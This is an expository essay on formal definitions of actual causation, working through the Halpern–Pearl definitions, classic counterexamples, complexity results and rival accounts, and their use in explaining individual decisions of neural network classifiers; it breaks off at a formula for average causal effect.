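# Actual Causation and the Explanation of Neural Network Classifier Decisions

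## Causal models, interventions and the question of what caused one decision

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the events that brought it about. Courts deal with it when they decide whether a driver's speed caused a particular crash, and philosophers have long argued over what makes the answer true. In the last quarter-century, computer scientists have also written mathematical definitions of actual causation, and some of them now apply these definitions to neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, each of which adds up its inputs using learned weights and passes on a result. A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and gives it one of a fixed set of labels. According to Chockler and Halpern (2024) in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, a good explanation of such a system answers why the network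 classified a particular input the way it did.

A simple example is a spam filter with a single unit and three yes-or-no inputs: whether the message contains the word "prize", whether it contains the word "winner", and whether it contains a link. Each word has weight 2, the link has weight 1, and the filter labels a message as spam if the total is at least 2. One message contains both words and a link, so its total is 5 and the filter labels it spam.

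Every number in this decision is known, but it is still unclear what caused the label. One could name "prize" or "winner", since either word alone is enough to produce it. One could also name the pair, or say that neither word mattered, since removing either one alone would not have changed the label. The arithmetic is compatible with all of these answers because it shows only what happened. A causal claim also concerns what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to decide which alternatives are relevant.

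The same gap exists in larger systems such as AlphaGo, the deep neural network that repeatedly beat human champions at Go. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) points out that AlphaGo's engineers can record all its parameters and every state it passes through, but this does not tell them which part of the pattern on the board caused a given move. The mechanism is known here, whereas in medicine ignorance of it would be the problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs, since the network's own computation fully explains how any valid input turns into an output. The engineers still need a definition of "cause" to apply to that computation.

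### General and actual causation

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about general causation, while "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year" is a claim about actual causation (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). Either kind of claim can hold without the other. For example, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes a cigarette that caused a house fire, though smoking a cigarette does not generally burn a house down.

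The general question about a classifier is whether a feature tends to affect its decisions, and the actual question is whether the feature affected a particular decision. In the spam filter, "prize" matters in general because deleting it changes the label of any message that contains it without "winner". In the message above, deleting it does not change the label. A feature's importance score, averaged over thousands of messages, therefore does not explain why one message was filtered. A feature with a tiny average importance may also have decided a single case.

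Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the difference as one between looking forward, to ask whether one variable could change another, and looking back with all the facts of a scenario, to ask whether this value of the one variable caused that value of the other. They add that many of the subtleties of the subject appear only when looking back. Their method answers the backward-looking question using general causal knowledge. For example, they work out what started a forest fire one June day from the facts of that day and the knowledge that lightning can start forest fires. Assuming causal knowledge in order to find causes may look circular, but they reply that they are only interpreting claims about single events in terms of general ones, not trying to reduce causation to something else.

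### A forest fire in three equations

The general knowledge takes the form of a causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Background ("exogenous") variables get their values from outside the model, and a setting of these variables is called a context. Each ordinary ("endogenous") variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. Formally, a causal model is a pair *M* = (*S*, *F*), where *S* lists the variables and the values each can take, and *F* contains one function for each ordinary variable.

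Halpern's standard example has three ordinary variables, each of them 0 or 1. *MD* is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, *L* is 1 if lightning strikes, and *FF* is 1 if the forest burns down. A single background variable holds a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*), and the equations are:

- *MD* = *i*
- *L* = *j*
- *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*)

The last equation takes the larger of the two values, so either event is enough for a fire. If the fire needs both, the equation becomes *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*). In the context (1, 1), the match drops, the lightning strikes and the forest burns under either equation.

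A causal graph shows the same structure without the equations. It has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second one's equation depends on the first, so here arrows run from the background variable to *MD* and *L*, and from these to *FF*. The arrows never form a loop, so one can solve the equations in order, and each context determines every other value in the model. A feedforward image classifier has the same form, with many more variables.

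The modeller chooses the variables, and this choice limits the possible answers because only ordinary variables can be causes. If the modeller leaves out oxygen or treats it as background, it cannot be a cause of the fire. Halpern and Pearl remark that an analyst of fires on Mount Everest might want to include it. They regard this dependence on the model as a virtue because it turns a disagreement about causes into a disagreement about which model better represents the case. For a neural network, the modeller might choose single pixels, larger patches, or properties such as "has a beard" as variables. The learned weights are usually part of the equations, in which case they cannot be causes of a decision.

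### Intervening and observing

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, overriding its equation. To prevent the lightning, we replace *L* = *j* with *L* = 0, keep the other equations and solve again. Halpern writes this intervention as *L* ← 0. In the context (1, 1), it gives the following results.

| Intervention | *FF* if either event is enough | *FF* if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
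| none | 1 | 1 |
| *L* ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *MD* ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *L* ← 0 and *MD* ← 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equations work in only one direction. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, which computes the left side from the right. If a fire crew puts out the fire (*FF* ← 0), it does not follow that the lightning never struck. The intervention need not be a human action, since a cloudburst could also put out the fire.

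Observation follows different rules from intervention. Someone who sees that the forest is not burning, and knows that either event would have been enough to burn it, can conclude that there was no lightning. The fire crew sees the same unburnt trees but cannot conclude this. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, illustrate the difference with neighbours who run their sprinkler only in the dry seasons. Seeing the sprinkler off is evidence of the rainy season, but turning it off by hand does not bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. *p*(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* after observing *A*, and *p*(*B* | do(*A*)) is the probability of *B* after forcing *A* to happen.

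The distinction between observing and intervening applies directly to the study of classifiers. A researcher who sorts photographs into faces with and without beards, then compares the labels, is only observing, and the two groups will also differ in age, hair and much else. Altering the pixels of one photograph is an intervention. In this simple case, the theory has so far added little more than a name for what engineers already do when they change an input and check the output.

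### The but-for test

The obvious way to define causes using interventions is the but-for test from law. *A* caused *B* if *B* would not have occurred but for *A*. In a causal model, *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome in a given context if both actually occur and setting *X* to some other value *x*′, with nothing else held fixed, would prevent the outcome. When the fire needs both the match and the lightning, each is a but-for cause, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The test is easier to pass for variables with many values, because only one alternative has to change the outcome. A pixel with 256 levels of brightness passes if at least one of the other 255 changes the label.

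The idea goes back to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which its effect would never have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Hume offered this as a restatement of a different definition, on which things like the cause are always followed by things like the effect, and he did not develop it. Later empiricists avoided it because they found claims about what would have happened too obscure. David Lewis revived the idea in 1973 with an account of when such claims are true. Roughly, "if *A* were the case, *C* would be the case" is true if some possible world with both *A* and *C* is more like the actual world than any world with *A* and without *C*.

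Lewis's account needs a measure of similarity between worlds, and critics have attacked the one he gave. It must also rule out reasoning backwards from the absence of an effect to the absence of its cause. An intervention in a causal model meets both needs. Halpern and Pearl note that one can take the closest world to be the solution of the equations after the intervention. Because the equations run only from causes to effects, the causes of the changed variable stay as they were.

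### Two rocks and one bottle

In the version of the example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and the rocks shatter it. Let *ST* and *BT* stand for the two throws and *BS* for the shattering, with the equation *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*). If either *ST* or *BT* is set to 0, the other child's rock still breaks the bottle, so neither throw is a but-for cause. By this test, nothing that either child did caused the bottle to break, which is hard to accept.

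This is overdetermination, in which several events occur together and each is enough for the outcome without the others. The left-hand column of the fire table has the same structure, and so do "prize" and "winner" in the spam filter. Lewis thought that we lack clear judgements about such cases, which makes them poor tests of a theory. They are harder to set aside with classifiers. Mueller argues that simultaneous redundant causes, though rare in the everyday world, should be common in neural networks, where many units in a layer have similar functions. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that contributions inside a network often add up, so that removing one has a detectable effect.

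If Suzy throws a little earlier, her rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. This is preemption, where one event produces the outcome and a backup that would otherwise have produced it is prevented from doing so. Most people firmly believe that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, but neither throw passes the but-for test here either. Courts see the same pattern when two fires approach a house and one reaches it first.

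Lewis tried to repair the test by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. This works for two assassins, one of whom holds his fire when he sees the other pull her trigger. The victim's death depends on her bullet in flight, because her partner has given up by then, and the bullet depends on her having taken aim. The repair fails for Suzy. If her rock vanished in mid-air, the bottle would still break, so the breaking does not depend on the rock's flight and no chain connects it to her throw.

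We could also describe the outcome more finely. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken a moment later, which would perhaps have been a different shattering. Lewis declined to make this a general policy because it produces too many causes. For example, if a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death. The same problem arises in the spam filter. If we ask what caused the total of exactly 5 instead of what caused the label, both words pass the but-for test, but so does the link, even though it cannot change the label of any message.

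The equation *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*) fits the simultaneous throws and the staggered ones equally well. Someone who could only switch the throws on and off and watch the bottle would get the same four results in both cases. The difference that makes Suzy's throw the cause in the staggered case must therefore lie between the throws and the shattering, in whose rock hit the bottle. The Halpern–Pearl solution relies on this intermediate step.

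### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Theorists of causation call a statement counterfactual if it concerns what would have happened under an intervention. One starts with the case at hand, changes something in it and works out the consequences. Parafita and Vitrià give the example of a classifier that has labelled a woman's face as a woman's, and ask how the prediction would have changed if the face had had a beard. The prediction might well have stayed the same.

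Many machine learning papers use "counterfactual" in a different sense, for a nearby input that gets a different label. The search starts from the desired outcome. One looks for the message most similar to the original that the filter does not label as spam, and finds one without "prize" or "winner". A message that lacks only "prize" is not a counterfactual in this sense, because it is still labeled spam, but it does answer the causal counterfactual question of what label the original would get if "prize" were removed. Several methods generate such nearby inputs automatically to help explain a classifier's output.

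Parafita and Vitrià object that a nearby input can mislead about causes. A search that only requires the label to change may alter features that merely accompany the one that matters, and a reader who compares the two pictures will then attribute the new label to the wrong feature. The objection is strongest when features depend on one another, as the properties of a face do. The spam filter's three inputs are independent of one another, and its nearby message is itself the result of an intervention that sets both words to 0 at once.

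## How the Halpern–Pearl definition picks out a cause

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have caused the same outcome without it. Halpern and Pearl keep the test but apply it while holding some other variables fixed. These fixed variables form a contingency, and an event can be a cause if the outcome depends on it under at least one permitted contingency.

The hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow. If we may fix any variable at any value, Billy's throw counts as a cause just as Suzy's does, because the outcome would have depended on it if she had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl restricted the choice in 2001 and tightened the restriction in 2005. In 2015 Halpern proposed a simpler rule, under which we may fix a variable only at the value it actually had. Chockler and Halpern apply this version, called the modified definition, to image classifiers.

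### The three conditions

Take a causal model *M* and a context *u*. Let *X* stand for one variable or several, *x* for their actual values and *φ* for the outcome. The notation (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *φ* means that *φ* is true once we solve the equations of *M* in the context *u*. Square brackets mark an intervention, so [*X* ← *x*′]¬*φ* means that *φ* would be false if we set *X* to *x*′. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *φ* in (*M*, *u*) if it meets these requirements:

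- AC1: both *X* = *x* and *φ* are true in (*M*, *u*).
- AC2: for some set *W* of ordinary variables, with actual values *w*, and some alternative setting *x*′ of *X*, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬*φ*.
- AC3: no strict subset of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 applies the but-for test under a contingency, requiring that some change to *X* would have prevented the outcome with the variables in *W* held at their actual values. If *W* is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause. AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

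Halpern calls the combination of *W*, *w* and *x*′ a witness. One witness is enough to make something a cause, however odd the situation it describes, and several of the objections below start from this.

Keeping a variable at its actual value makes a difference only if the variable would otherwise have changed in response to the intervention on *X*. The contingency therefore matters when there are intermediate steps between the candidate cause and the outcome.

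### The rocks, worked through

Halpern and Pearl add two such steps to the story of the bottle. *SH* is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and *BH* is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. With *ST* and *BT* for the throws and *BS* for the shattering, the equations are:

- *SH* = *ST*
- *BH* = min(*BT*, 1 − *SH*)
- *BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

By the second equation, Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit. Both children throw, so *SH* = 1, *BH* = 0 and *BS* = 1.

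| Intervention | Contingency | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *ST* ← 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *ST* ← 0 | keep *BH* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *BT* ← 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *BT* ← 0 | keep *ST*, *SH* or *BH* as it was | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows the but-for test failing. In the third row, we also hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and the bottle survives, so AC2 holds. AC1 clearly holds, and AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause.

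No contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. Setting *BT* to 0 changes neither *SH* nor *BH*, so holding variables at their actual values makes no difference. Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still breaks. Billy's throw cannot be part of a larger cause either. To save the bottle we would have to change *ST* or *SH*, and each of these is already a cause on its own, so AC3 excludes the larger set.

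Halpern defends the rule by pointing to how people argue about such cases. If someone asks why we blame Suzy and not Billy, we reply that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. The contingency *BH* = 0 includes that fact in the test.

The equation for *BH* gives Suzy's rock priority because her rock arrives first in the story, and the model has to represent that somewhere. This may look like assuming the conclusion, but Halpern answers that the analysis would stay the same if the context determined whose rock arrives first, or if the bottle had a separate variable for each moment.

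Without *SH* and *BH*, the model is *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*), and Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. When we set *ST* to 0, the only other variable we can hold fixed is *BT*, at its actual value of 1, and the bottle still breaks. The same is true of Billy's throw, so under the modified definition only the two throws together are a cause. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) calls the model without *SH* and *BH* the naive model.

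Automated decisions can have the same structure. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit score of male applicants only and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. She would still be rejected if we changed only her gender, because the bank would then check her credit, or if we changed only her credit, because the bank would never look at it. But if we change her gender while keeping fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause of the rejection and her credit is not.

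Someone who could only change the two inputs and watch the output could not tell that Alice's gender, rather than her credit, caused her rejection. They would see that the bank requires applicants to be male and to have good credit, and the two requirements would look symmetrical. A bank that checked credit first, and gender only if the credit was good, would accept and reject exactly the same people, but Alice's credit would be the cause of her rejection there. The theory adds to input-and-output testing here by using the order in which the bank checks its requirements.

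### Forest fires with one match or two

Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in the dry forest, with the second match replacing the lightning. If it takes both matches to start the fire, each match is a separate but-for cause.

If one match is enough to start the fire, neither match passes the but-for test, even with the other held at its actual value. Only changing both prevents the fire. The pair satisfies AC2 and neither match does so alone, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls each event in such a set part of a cause, and he adds that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to such a part.

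The size of the set depends on how much redundancy there is. If a third arsonist also drops a match and one match is still enough to start the fire, the cause is all three matches together. If the fire needs two matches and all three arsonists drop one, any two of the matches form a cause, because removing two leaves only one.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each match is a cause by itself, whether the fire needed both matches or only one. When one match is enough, these versions let us suppose that the second arsonist dropped nothing, and the fire then depends on the first. Halpern sees merit in both approaches. Calling each match a cause is closer to ordinary speech, but the modified definition distinguishes fires that needed both matches from fires that needed only one.

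In the spam filter example, the message contained "prize", "winner" and a link. Under the modified definition, the cause of the label is the pair of words. Removing both lowers the total to 1, below the threshold of 2, while removing either word along with the link leaves it too high. Each word is therefore part of a cause, but the link is not. The contingency makes no difference here because the inputs do not affect one another and there are no intermediate steps. Searching for the smallest sets of inputs whose removal changes the label would give the same answer.

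Halpern's example of a polluted river also involves contributions that add up. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because B's pollution would not be enough on its own. Halpern is unsure about the last verdict, since the law would typically treat B as contributing too. He suggests leaving B's share to a separate account of blame.

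### What the earlier versions permitted

The original 2001 version divides the ordinary variables into two groups, *Z* and *W*, with the candidate cause *X* in *Z*. We may then set *W* to any values *w*, including values it did not actually have. The first part of AC2 is the same but-for test as before, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬*φ*. The second part restricts this choice by requiring that the outcome still occur when *X* has its actual value and *W* is set to *w*, even if we return any of the variables in *Z* to their actual values.

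To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we can suppose that Billy did not throw. The bottle then breaks if and only if Suzy throws, and both parts hold. To test Billy's throw, we suppose that Suzy did not throw. The first part holds, but the second fails because when we return *BH* to its actual value of 0, Billy throws, no rock hits, and the bottle stays whole.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in 2003 where the safeguard was too weak. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so that *D* = max(min(*A*, *B*), *C*). In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the original version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because we may suppose that B shot and C did not, and the death then depends on whether A loaded the gun. This result seems wrong, since nobody fired the gun that A loaded.

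Halpern and Pearl responded in 2005 by strengthening the second part of the definition. They required the outcome to occur even if we apply only some of the changes in *W* and let the other variables there take their usual course. If C does not shoot and we leave B alone, B does not shoot either and the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun does not count as a cause. The modified definition rules it out in one step, because C would still have killed the prisoner if A had not loaded the gun.

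The updated version also faced counterexamples. In one, from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. The first is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The first switch matches neither of the others, but the definition counts it as a cause of the lamp being lit, because if the second switch were also at 1, moving the first from 1 to 0 would turn off the lamp.

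In an example from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A beats B in an election by 17 votes to 2. With only two candidates, the votes for B are not causes of A's victory. If there is also a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the votes for B become causes. This is because if eight of A's supporters had voted for C, making the result 9–2–8, one of B's voters could have produced a tie between A and C by switching to C.

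In a third case, "bogus prevention", an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. Under the updated version, the antidote counts as a cause of survival because we may suppose that the coffee contained poison.

| Event in question | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loads a gun that nobody fires | cause | no | no |
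| the lamp switch that matches no other | cause | cause | no |
| a vote for B in the 17–2–0 election | cause | cause | no |
| the antidote in unpoisoned coffee | cause | cause | part of a cause |

All these mistakes come from giving variables values they did not actually have. The modified definition allows this only for the candidate cause. It also needs no second part to AC2, since leaving *X* and *W* at their actual values changes nothing and the outcome still occurs by AC1.

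Halpern proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under both earlier versions. The proof moves the other events in the cause into the contingency, at their changed values, so that the outcome depends on the remaining event. The converse does not hold, as the lamp and the election show.

### The cost of checking

Checking AC2 directly requires searching through the sets of variables that might be held fixed, and each added variable doubles the number of sets. Complexity theory measures this difficulty more exactly. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer can be verified quickly given a suitable hint, and it is NP-complete if it is also as hard as anything in NP. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that meets a given condition in every possible case?",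 which most researchers believe are harder still.

| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if all variables have two values, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | the same, since every cause is a single event |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the result in the first row in 2002, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the second, and Halpern proved the third. The D classes arise because a set of events has to pass two tests. In the modified definition, AC2 requires that some witness exists, and checking this is an NP problem. AC3 requires that no smaller set has a witness, and checking this is a co-NP problem. D₁ᴾ combines the two. In the updated definition, each test is one level harder because the guard in AC2 adds a "for every" condition.

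Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete by turning any logical formula over the variables *X*₁ to *X*ₙ into a causal model. Each of these variables copies another variable, *X*₀, and the outcome *Y* is 1 exactly if *X*₀ is 1 and the formula is true. In a context where everything is 0, setting *X*₀ to 1 turns all the copies to 1, except those we hold at 0. So *X*₀ = 0 is a cause of *Y* = 0 exactly if some choice of copies to hold makes the formula true. The difficulty lies in finding this choice, the contingency, because it amounts to finding values that satisfy the formula, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

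These results concern the worst case, but the growth in running time also appears in small experiments. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a Columbia University technical report, gives running times for several definitions on random models with two-valued variables. The program for the modified definition, which checked whether an event belonged to any minimal cause, exceeded its ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. An image classifier has thousands of pixels, so an exact check of this kind is infeasible unless the model has special structure to exploit.

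### Different variables, different causes

Halpern's variations on the forest fire, like the rock example, show that a verdict can depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose that lightning and one match are each enough to start the fire, and that both occur. With only the three variables *L*, *MD* and *FF*, the two together are the cause. We can then add variables for whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0, removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each is now a cause by itself.

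We could also add just one variable, *B*, which is 1 if there is a match and no lightning, and write *FF* = max(*L*, *B*). Holding *B* at 0 then makes the lightning a cause, and the match is not part of any cause. If we instead add a variable that is 1 if there is lightning and no match, and rewrite the equation accordingly, the match is a cause and the lightning is not part of any. In all these models, the same combinations of lightning and match produce a fire.

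Halpern considers this a feature. In his view, including *B* means that we care whether the fire was due to lightning, but not about other details of how it came about. In another of his examples, five people vote under a complicated rule. In the simple model, only one voter is a cause of the result, though he thinks a second should be too. He makes the second voter a cause by adding variables for which clause of the rule decided the vote.

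This reply is convincing when the extra variable records something we can check independently, such as whether a rock touched the glass. It is weaker when the only reason to add the variable is that it gives the expected answer. The equation for *B* has the same form as the one for Billy's hit, but nothing in the story of the fire gives lightning priority over the match. Two people could agree on every fact about the fire and still disagree about its cause because they chose different variables, and the definition does not settle who is right.

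### Does a cause depend on what is normal?

Halpern (2008) argues in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that causation depends on more than the equations. In the unpoisoned coffee example, the victim survives if the assassin withholds the poison or the bodyguard adds the antidote, so survival is the larger of two values, just as the fire is when either match is enough. Most people would call both matches causes of the fire, but would not call the antidote a cause of survival. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the two cases alike. The modified definition does so too, since the antidote and the withheld poison together form a cause.

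Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock propose adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A witness then counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. To show that the antidote is part of a cause, we have to imagine that the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. If that is not at least as normal as what actually happened, the antidote no longer counts as part of a cause.

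The normality ranking matters more in a variant where the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Holding the poison fixed makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival under all three versions, though the bodyguard only averted a danger that he had created. Halpern rejects this witness as abnormal because the assassin adds poison without the antidote being there, which contradicts the story. However, the witness for Suzy's throw breaks an equation in a similar way, since Billy throws accurately and nothing stops his rock, yet it doesn't hit. To count Suzy's throw as a cause but not the antidote, we have to judge that an unexplained miss is normal enough and an unprompted poisoning is not, and the equations don't determine that judgement.

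Another option is to leave normality out of the definition and use it to explain what people choose to say. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from an "egalitarian" notion on which every contributing factor is a cause. A speaker then picks the one most informative to the listener. If Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, "I was just in Rome" is a good answer unless he already knows that she was there or that it rained all week. Their formal model of such conversations reproduces known effects of norms on people's causal judgements without a normality ranking in the definition of cause. If they are right, our reluctance to mention the antidote may come from how we choose what to tell a listener, and the definition does not have to reproduce it.

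Urbaniak and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that the definition lets a single witness settle whether something is a cause. In one of their examples, someone drops a match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the match falls two hundred feet away and singes a passing squirrel, which runs in panic to the petrol station and sets it alight. The match is a cause in both cases, but the definition cannot rank it as less of one in the second. They replace the search for one witness with a score averaged over many, weighted by how plausible each is, and prove that under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

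They also tested how the contingencies affect the score. It ranks Alice's gender above her credit as a cause of her rejection when contingencies are included, and below it when they are left out. Averaging lets a computer sample contingencies instead of trying them all, but a sample can miss a rare witness, and they concede that finding one may in the worst case take as much computation as the full search. The analyst also has to choose the weights, which raises the question of what is normal again in another form.

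### Rival definitions

Several rival definitions also hold variables at their actual values but restrict which ones. Under Hitchcock's 2001 definition, we choose a single path of arrows from cause to outcome and freeze every variable off that path. Halpern's counterexample is a variable *A* that switches on both *B* and *C*, either of which produces the outcome. Without *A* there is no outcome, so *A* is a but-for cause. But if we choose the path through *B*, we have to freeze *C*, which still produces the outcome without *A*. The same problem arises on the path through *C*, where *B* is frozen, so *A* is not a cause under Hitchcock's definition.

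Lee and Bareinboim raise a different problem with the modified definition. A switch *S* sends current through one of two circuits, *C*₁ = *S* or *C*₂ = 1 − *S*, and a light *Y* = max(*C*₁, *C*₂) comes on either way. They take it as clear that the position of the switch does not cause the light to be on, but the modified definition counts it as a cause. When *S* = 1, we can hold *C*₂ at its actual value of 0 and set *S* to 0. Then *C*₁ is also 0, and the light goes out.

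Halpern had discussed a similar case, in which an engineer sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. Her flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if the model has one variable for the track taken, or if it has variables for whether each track is blocked. If the model instead has a separate variable for whether the train is on each track, the flip is a cause, and Halpern appeals to normality to rule it out. Lee and Bareinboim want a definition that does not need normality.

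They distinguish dependence, where the outcome would have been different without the cause, from production, where the cause brings about the outcome through a chain of steps. Their definition has three main requirements:

- The outcome must depend on the candidate under some contingency. The contingency may use values that did not occur, but only for variables that changing the candidate would leave alone.
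- There must be a path from the candidate to the outcome on which every intermediate step changes and is itself a cause.
- The alternative value of the candidate must not meet the first two requirements in its own right.

Flipping the switch changes both circuits, so neither circuit can be part of the contingency. The light stays on after the flip, so the switch is not a cause. Suzy's throw does not affect whether Billy throws, so we may suppose that he does not, and whether the bottle shatters then depends on her throw. Her rock's hit is also a cause, which completes the path from her throw to the shattering. Billy's throw is not a cause because the only path from it runs through his rock's hit, which is 0 whether or not he throws.

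Lee and Bareinboim's table compares their results with those of earlier definitions. One of these, by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens (2018), requires that the alternative value would not also have produced the outcome.

| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | yes | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | no | no |
| Beckers's later definitions | yes | yes |
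| Lee and Bareinboim | no | yes |

By their standard, only the last row is right in both columns. The result still depends on the choice of variables, as they acknowledge. If we leave the two hits out of Suzy's story and treat Billy's readiness as given, the bottle breaks whether or not she throws, so the story has the same structure as the switch. Any definition that denies that the switch is a cause must then also deny that Suzy's throw is one.

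They also note that a backup who holds off after seeing someone else act has this structure. The two assassins were such a case, and Lewis's chain of events gave the right answer there. If the second assassin fires exactly when the first does not, their definition does not count the first one's shot as a cause of the death unless the model includes a further variable, such as the second assassin's readiness to fire. The modified definition counts it as a cause in either model, because we can hold fixed that the second assassin did not shoot. Rejecting switches as causes can therefore give a counterintuitive result in the assassin case, where intuition is at least as firm.

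Their method is faster on sparse models, with a median time under a second for 20 variables when each depends directly on at most three others. The speed guarantee weakens quickly as the number of direct dependencies per variable grows, and a unit in a neural network may have thousands of inputs. The definition so far covers only single events, and they leave joint causes to future work.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions the practice of testing definitions against such stories. He argues that intuitions about examples are often subjective, and that researchers should first ask what claims about actual causes are for. In his view, these claims help people learn and communicate causal models. A model is often just the simplest one that fits the available data, so we should also consider what would follow if it were slightly wrong.

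He does this by removing certain arrows from the causal graph and replacing the missing influence with chance. One event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in some permitted simplification of the graph. In Suzy's case, he removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering. The bottle now breaks if Suzy's rock hits, and may or may not break otherwise. Without her throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause.

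According to Lee and Bareinboim, this definition wrongly makes the switch a cause, because one can remove the arrow from the unused circuit to the light. Beckers could reply that a clash with intuition about one example should not decide the matter. But his approach then needs some other test, and so far his new definition has given almost the same results as his earlier one.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation, including his own, is the right one. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Software research provides some evidence of this kind. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues report that the 2005 revision, prompted by an example about a prisoner and an unfired gun, gave more intuitive results than the original when used to find which part of a program made it violate its specification.

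## Intervening on a network: what is changed and to what value

A trained neural network comes with its own equations and, as Mueller noted, a complete causal graph. In the examples about rocks and forest fires, someone has to write the equations, and people can disagree about them. An experimenter can set any unit in the network to any value, run the rest as before and read off the exact result. She can also run the same input repeatedly, changing one thing each time, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

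The choice of intervention remains open. Someone who covers part of a photograph has to decide how much to cover, what to cover it with and how different the output must be to count as changed. Each decision can affect which parts of the photograph turn out to be causes.

### The network as a causal model

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) was an early proposal to explain networks with causal models. It turns a feedforward network directly into a causal model in which each neuron is a variable, and the neuron's equation is the function that computes its activation from the layer below. Background variables set the inputs. One of them may affect several inputs at once, as the light in a scene affects neighbouring pixels, but no input affects another.

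Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden neurons and leaves only inputs and outputs. The smaller model gives the same output for every input but lacks the intermediate steps. Those steps separated Suzy's throw from Billy's, and Alice's gender from her credit, so the smaller model cannot support verdicts of that kind.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own state back in, so the arrows in its causal graph form a loop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the loop by giving each time step its own variables. If the network's output at one step becomes its input at the next, an intervention on an early input also changes the later ones.

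### Why average effects answer the general question

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this model to measure the average causal effect of an input *xᵢ* with value *α* on an output *y*:

ACE(*xᵢ* = *α*) = E[*y* | do(*xᵢ* = *α*)] − baseline

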